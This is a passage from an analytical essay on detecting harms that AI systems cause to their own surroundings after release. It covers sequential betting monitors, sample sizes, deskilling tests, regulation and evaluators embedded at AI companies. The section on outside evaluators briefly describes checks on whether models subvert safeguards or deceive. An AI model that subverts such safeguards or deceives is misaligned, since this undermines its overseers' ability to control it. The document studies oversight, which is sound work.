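After release, the hospital can observe only the first term. Boeken and colleagues prove that it can't recover the second without a randomised trial or extra assumptions. One useful assumption is that the system affects patients only through a recorded decision.

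Suppose doctors gave early treatment to 30 percent of high-risk patients before an alarm existed, and give it to 80 percent now. Current records show that 5 percent of those treated early die, compared with 15 percent of the others. The death rate with the alarm is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 percent. Without it, the rate would be 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 15 = 12 percent, so the alarm saves about 5 in every 100 high-risk patients. The estimate fails if doctors choose whom to treat early for reasons missing from the records, or if the alarm changes anything else about the patients' care. The hospital must also have recorded the 30 percent figure before it introduced the alarm.

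### Tests that people can check at any time

Monitoring teams want to look at their results every week, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for one look at the end. If a team applies a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate ten times as the data build up, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes newer tests that remain valid however often a team checks the results and whenever it decides to stop.

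These tests work like a series of bets. Suppose a system failed in 1 percent of cases at launch. A monitor starts with one dollar and bets that the rate has risen to 2 percent, doubling its money after each failure and losing about 1 percent after each success. If the rate is still 1 percent, the bet is fair, so the monitor gains nothing on average and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the rate has risen to 2 percent, the monitor will typically reach 20 dollars after about 770 cases. The team can therefore check the total at any time and raise an alarm once it reaches 20 dollars.

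This particular bet loses money if failures become rarer, so it would miss a self-confirming effect that lowered the measured failure rate. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid choosing the direction beforehand. Their monitor reads a stream of text or images, guesses how recent items differ from older ones, and bets on that guess before seeing the next item. With f for the current guess, written as a score, the return on a new item X is its score minus the average score of m stored items Z from before any change:

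$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i), \qquad M_t = (1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t).$$

M is the monitor's total winnings, and λ sets the size of the bet. The monitor adds a new dollar at every step because the change could begin at any time. If it raises an alarm when M reaches 1,000, it should process at least about 1,000 items on average before a false alarm. In practice, as few as 30 stored items were enough to keep false alarms under control.

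Zhou and colleagues tried this on an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco. They used notes from the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe. Monitors that adapted their guesses detected the change much faster than monitors that tracked something fixed in advance. One version, which used a language model to put its guesses into words, reported that doctors were reorganising the drafts or cutting unnecessary text less often.

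Doctors might edit less because the drafts are better or because they have stopped reading them carefully. In this case many rheumatologists said the notes had improved, which supports the first explanation. The monitor alone could not have shown which explanation was right, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the differences it finds may not be the root cause.

### How many cases does it take?

Serious failures are rare, so every method that depends on observing them needs many cases. Researchers need about 235,000 cases in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 failures per 10,000 cases, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even then, they would expect only about 24 failures in one group and 47 in the other.

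Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for the smallest useful number of cases per group, which simplifies to

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2p(1-p)}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2},$$

where α<sub>0</sub> and α<sub>1</sub> are the two failure rates and p is their average. It gives about 115,000 for the same rise. The figure is lower because it is the point at which an average result just reaches significance, so a study of that size would miss the rise about half the time. They call the effects that are too small for a given budget "regions of indistinguishability".

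OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations in its simulated deployments, so it could easily collect 470,000. A hospital with 20,000 patients a year would need more than 23 years to collect that many cases. Grading errors increase the number needed. If an automatic grader catches every real failure but also flags one good reply in 1,000, the two rates will appear to be 11 and 12 in 10,000, and each group will need about 1.8 million cases.

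Drift is much easier to detect if a team samples the kind of conversation where the failures occur. If all the failures occur in the 1 percent of conversations that concern medication, the failure rate there rises from 1 to 2 percent, and about 2,300 of those conversations per group are enough to detect the change. But a team that samples only those conversations will miss failures that appear elsewhere as people find new uses for the system.

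### Can people still work without it?

Testing a safeguard can often show that it has weakened long before there are enough real accidents to reveal it. Suppose a company relies on its staff to catch an AI's mistakes. It can slip known mistakes into practice cases and count how many the staff find. With about 60 mistakes in each round, it would have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 70 percent.

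The company should also test how well people do the job with the system turned off, because this skill can change separately from the skill of checking the system's work. A programmer may still write good code by hand but have stopped reading the agent's code closely. Another may check the agent's code carefully but be unable to take over when the agent is unavailable.

A fixed set of archived cases would have helped with the Polish colonoscopy study. If doctors had examined comparable recordings before and after the software was introduced, a different mix of patients could not have caused a drop in their scores. But recordings test only part of the skill, since a doctor also has to move the instrument well enough to bring a growth into view. Scores could fall for other reasons, such as tiredness, so the test still needs a comparison group at centres without the software.

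People try harder when they know they are being tested, so their scores may overstate how carefully they normally work. Hidden tests are more realistic, but a mistake planted in a real patient's record is dangerous if nobody removes it. Staff are also likely to resist testing if managers use the results to decide who keeps their job. New staff who have always worked with AI have no earlier score, so the company has to compare them with what beginners could do before the system arrived.

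### Measuring the surroundings

Some of the most useful warnings come from measuring how much people rely on a model rather than how well it performs. In 1987 the fit between option prices and the formula showed no sign of danger, but the amount of money under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled in a year. An equivalent measure for AI would be the share of an important task, such as checking insurance claims, that people now leave to AI without reviewing its work.

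The variety of systems matters as well, because users of the same model may all suffer from the same mistake at once. Economists have a simple measure of variety. If the suppliers' shares of the work are s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on, the effective number of suppliers is

$$\frac{1}{s_1^2+s_2^2+\dots}.$$

Three suppliers with equal shares count as 3, but three with shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent count as only about 1.5. The measure overstates variety if products with different names run on the same model.

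An organisation can find out how dependent it is on an AI system by switching the system off for a day in a few randomly chosen offices and recording delays, errors and recovery time. Unplanned outages provide similar evidence without an experiment, but they may happen when demand is unusually high. A one-day test shows how people cope with a sudden loss of the system, but not how well they would work without it after a month of practice.

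These measures show how much damage a failure could do and how quickly people could respond, so they are best used to decide where to run the more expensive tests. They don't show harm directly, because heavy dependence can be reasonable, as it is when hospitals depend on electricity.

Auditors have started to include such effects. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adopts six categories of monitoring from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Four cover how well the system works, its infrastructure, its security and its compliance with rules. The other two cover its large-scale impact and how people interact with it. Vadlamani and colleagues write that there are no good benchmarks for interaction between people and AI, and that audits of large-scale impact often have to follow a system for a long time.

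They also recommend that auditors specify exactly what counts as a violation. Their example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across racial groups. Both used the same data but defined fairness differently. If auditors don't fix a definition before seeing the results, each side can pick the one that suits it.

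### Is it right to withhold a useful system?

Every holdout denies some people a system that may help them. If an alarm saves one patient in 1,000, withholding it from 5,000 patients for a year will result in about five more deaths. Random predictions can also do harm. A lender that raises interest rates at random to study defaults will push some borrowers into default, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that lending regulations are currently an obstacle to such an experiment.

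A holdout is most justified when nobody knows whether the system helps. The hospital in the radiotherapy example believed it was sparing patients pointless side effects. If it had continued to treat a random group of patients with fast-growing tumours, it would have discovered that the treatment was keeping some of them alive. Releasing a system to everyone at once is also an experiment on the public, but its result is much harder to learn.

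Researchers can reduce the burden of a holdout in several ways. The holdout can be small, because precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller group. Comparing 5,000 people without a system to 95,000 with it is about as precise as comparing two groups of 9,500. With a betting test, researchers can end the holdout as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If a company can't supply everyone at once anyway, drawing lots for the order doesn't deny anyone something they could otherwise have had. Consent is a harder problem, because the driving assistant also endangers people who never agreed to take part.

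Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model at all when its effects are subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, unless some other method can detect those effects. That seems too strict as a general rule. A study that finds no effect still limits how large the effect could be, and a small possible harm may be acceptable from a system with a large proven benefit. The suggestion is more persuasive when the benefit is also unproven or the harm is irreversible.

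### What to record before release

Several of these methods depend on information that disappears once people start using the system.

| Record | Why it is hard to recover later |
|---|---|
| The launch version in working order, with its instructions, tools and filters | Developers retire old models and change their settings |
| A sample of cases and their outcomes from before release | Later cases may already reflect the system's influence |
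| How people decided without the system, such as which patients they treated | Their decisions change once they see its advice |
| How well people work unaided and how many planted mistakes they catch | They may lose practice, and new staff may never have had any |
| Harm rates in the areas that will get the system and in those that will not | Spillover can reach the comparison group |
| Definitions of harm, the grader and the alarm thresholds | People can adjust them to suit the results |
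| The suppliers in use, and how long the work takes without AI | Staff forget old procedures and companies cancel contracts |

From the first day of use, the developer also needs to log every prediction or piece of advice, what the person did with it, and the probabilities used in any random assignment. Storing all this has drawbacks, particularly for privacy, because the most informative cases are often medical records and private conversations. Storing only a small random sample reduces these drawbacks and is enough for some purposes, as Zhou and colleagues' 30 stored items suggest, but the sample won't contain enough rare failures to measure how often they happen.

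Sometimes an old archive can supply the missing baseline, as Common Crawl's pages from before 2022 did for Visokay and colleagues. Nobody has a similar archive of how well most professionals worked before they had AI.

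## Would current monitoring rules catch it?

Current monitoring rules would mostly not catch it. The rules in force in December 2026 generally require developers to check their own systems for faults, and to check again when they change those systems. A hospital can satisfy such rules without anyone noticing that its doctors are out of practice. The European Union has written the clearest exception, but it does not apply yet.

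### The EU's AI Act

The Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, their developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. An obvious example is policing software that learns from arrests made by the patrols it directed.

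The clause leaves out much of what earlier sections described. It would not cover the radiotherapy model, which does not learn after release. If the hospital did retrain the model, the new predictions would be accurate and hard to call biased. Colonoscopy software that makes doctors less careful doesn't alter its own inputs.

The article can also be read more broadly, because it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, lists feedback loops among the causes of distribution shift, which a robust model must withstand. Read this way, the article would also cover a frozen model whose own effects made it less accurate, but not the radiotherapy model, whose measured performance improves.

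Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. A provider who did this thoroughly could discover that a kidney model and a mortality model were interfering with each other. But the article does not require anyone to record how people worked before the system arrived, and users generally have to keep the system's logs for only six months.

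The monitoring duty also has a gap in policing, where a feedback loop is most likely. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's guide to the Act, explains that the duty does not cover law-enforcement authorities' sensitive operational data. An analyst would need those data to find a loop in police patrols. Software that ranks places rather than people may fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

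Providers must also report serious incidents, including any incident or malfunction that leads to a death. But in the radiotherapy example, the software works as designed and the extra deaths are all from cancer, so no single death would look like an incident.

The EU has postponed these requirements, so they are not yet urgent for providers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 so that Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 72 concerns only high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too. Systems already on the market before these dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, and a change in their environment alone would not end the exemption.

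The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already apply. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from them, test their models, restrict sales and impose fines. The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

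Most leading developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties, and it comes closer to addressing the problem than the Act does. Signatories agree to update a model's safety report if they have reason to think its argument no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in how people use the model, and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests. Self-caused shift fits both descriptions, but the company has to notice the change first. The Code also concentrates on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a developer could follow it without ever checking whether doctors had lost skill.

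### Medical devices, banks and California

The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI submit a "predetermined change control plan". In it, the maker describes planned updates, such as retraining on data from new patients, and the tests each new version must pass. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application.

The plan is a sensible way to handle software that changes, but it covers only changes to the software itself. If the maker's test measures only accuracy, a retrained radiotherapy model will pass it. The maker could also test whether patients live longer, which is the more useful test for a model that guides treatment.

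In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure medical AI in real use. Its questions covered drift, the signs that should trigger a response, and how clinicians' use of a device changes over time, which the Polish colonoscopy study tried to measure. The request for comment does not require hospitals or manufacturers to measure anything.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to keep checking whether changes in their customers, products or markets meant that a model needed replacing, and to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. But each bank applied this guidance to its own models, so it might miss losses like those of 1998, which came from many banks holding similar positions.

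Supervisors also count the days on which a bank's losses exceed its value-at-risk, which should happen about one day in a hundred, or two or three times in 250 trading days. Under the 1996 Basel rules, a bank that exceeded it on ten or more of those 250 days had to hold a third more capital against its trading positions. In a calm market the count stays low however many banks hold the same positions, so it would probably have given little warning before August 1998. By the time the count rises, forced selling has begun, and requiring banks to hold more capital can add to the selling.

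Under California's frontier-AI law, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An AI adviser that caused one extra death a week across the country would cause more than 50 deaths in a year, but it would not meet that definition because the deaths would be separate incidents.

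### What makes a company test again?

The companies' own frameworks mostly respond to changes in the model. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models, much more capable agents, and updates that brought an unexpected jump in ability. It also covered significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 relied on regular tests with alert thresholds low enough to give warning before a model reached a dangerous level of ability.

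OpenAI's deployment rule is broader than the others, but it covers only decisions OpenAI makes. The rule would not require a new test if a million users gradually stopped checking an agent's work, because the company would have changed nothing.

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, and outsiders have examined how the company applied it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review was part of a wider METR study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Testing a model alone cannot measure that speedup, because it also depends on how staff use the model.

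METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the closest things to a measurement of an AI system's effect on its surroundings, but it was hard to carry out and to publish. The evaluators wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

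### Outsiders inside the companies

METR could do this work because it had unusual access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with much the same access as the company's own risk assessors. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

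| Assessor | Company | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with access to its internal tools |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert safeguards in training, tests and internal use |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
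| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI describes the focus of its four assessors as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). None of them is assigned to find out how the public's habits, hospitals or other companies' systems have changed since a release. METR may have broad enough access at Anthropic to ask about such changes, but its published work there has been about risks from the models and about the company's own research.

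The assessors have moved to an earlier stage for a good reason. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. However, self-caused shift mostly appears later than the stage the assessors now focus on.

Evaluators working inside an AI company could still detect one kind of environmental change, because people at the company also use AI. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. The team might notice that engineers no longer read what an agent writes, which no test of the agent would show.

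Publishing such a finding could be difficult. Apollo Research cannot report what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently, and evidence about people's habits comes largely from these conversations. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can at least disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

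The other terms vary. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories, and it decides what falls within them. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

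OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

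### What a bank examiner can see

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. The last point is the strongest, because a bank cannot remove its examiners.

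The more important difference for effects that build up across companies is that a bank examiner's agency also examines the bank's rivals, so it can compare their positions and add them up. American brokers and exchanges also report their share and option orders to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which regulators ordered after the flash crash of 2010. Investigators of the 1987 crash had to assemble such records afterwards. The Task Force on that crash recommended circuit breakers and a single agency to coordinate the rules that affected shares, futures and options together.

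Monitoring in finance still misses some risks. Archegos, an American investment firm, made huge bets on the shares of a few companies through contracts with several banks, none of which knew how much it had bet through the others. When Archegos collapsed in 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion in total.

AI would be harder to supervise in this way because reliance on it has no unit that supervisors can add up, as they can with dollars. One company may count users and another conversations, and neither figure measures how often people act on an answer without checking it. AI companies also worry about leaks. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), the measures under discussion in October included barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare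 what is happening at several companies.

### The case against heavier monitoring

More monitoring would cost money and produce false alarms. If a company tracks 20 independent measures of its surroundings and tests each at the usual 5 percent level, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but then each measure needs more data to detect a real change. Large developers can afford the monitoring more easily than small ones, so heavy requirements might leave customers with fewer suppliers and more dependent on the same models.

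Privacy is a more serious objection. To find out whether a chatbot makes people dependent over six months, someone has to follow the same people for that long and, if they use several chatbots, link their records across companies. Many people would reasonably refuse, and a database of their most private conversations would itself be dangerous. Small samples and consent help, but people who consent may differ from those who don't.

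Monitoring also might not have prevented the harms described in earlier sections. The warnings about portfolio insurance in 1987 and the details of the rating models before 2008 were public, but nobody with the power to act on them did so in time. Wisconsin's dropout scores made no clear difference.

These cases support deciding in advance who must act more than they support collecting less information. They are a biased sample, because historians write less about dangers that monitoring averted. Still, they are evidence against rules that only require companies to file more reports.

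Auditors may also lack definite claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) discusses the risk that people lose control of AI. She warns that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies seldom make standardised claims that an outsider could prove false, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She would start by making the evidence public. Her objection is weaker for simple facts about the environment. For example, the STOC committee could learn from a count of the papers submitted to its conference without a theory of AI risk.

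### Who could see effects across several companies?

Suppose an insurer uses three companies' agents to process claims. One reads the documents, another checks the customer's history and the third sets the payment. Before the insurer used the agents, 10 in every 10,000 claims had a serious error. Each agent adds one more, so the rate is now 13. If one developer withholds its agent from some offices, those offices still use the other two, so the developer is comparing a rate of 12 with a rate of 13. It would need about 2 million claims in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The insurer could instead switch off all three agents in some offices and compare 10 with 13, which would take about 200,000 claims in each group for the same chance.

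In this case the customer is better placed to catch the problem than any of the developers, even though the developers know far more about the models. Vadlamani and colleagues make a similar point about audits in general. No group sees everything. A company's own staff have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

An insurer cannot see effects that spread beyond its own offices, such as changes in the web or in what junior doctors learn. Researchers with public data can see some of these, as they did with AI-written web pages and signed commits, but they can't see private conversations or company records. An evaluator with access to several developers could see some of what they miss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same month, so such access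 is possible. But it examined the risks from agents that each company used internally, not the combined effect of their products on everyone else.

Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of safety cases, which oversight bodies could use to compare systems and track changes over time. A regulator using it could notice that ten safety cases all relied on the same assumption, for example that an experienced person checks the output. The regulator would then have to send someone to find out whether experienced people were still checking.

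Governments are the most likely to have the power to require this. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The European Commission can already request information from every provider of a general-purpose model if it needs it to check compliance with the Act. Where systemic risk is at issue, the Commission could ask all providers for the same figures for the same month and add them up. For example, it could ask how many tasks of a certain kind people hand to agents without reviewing the results.
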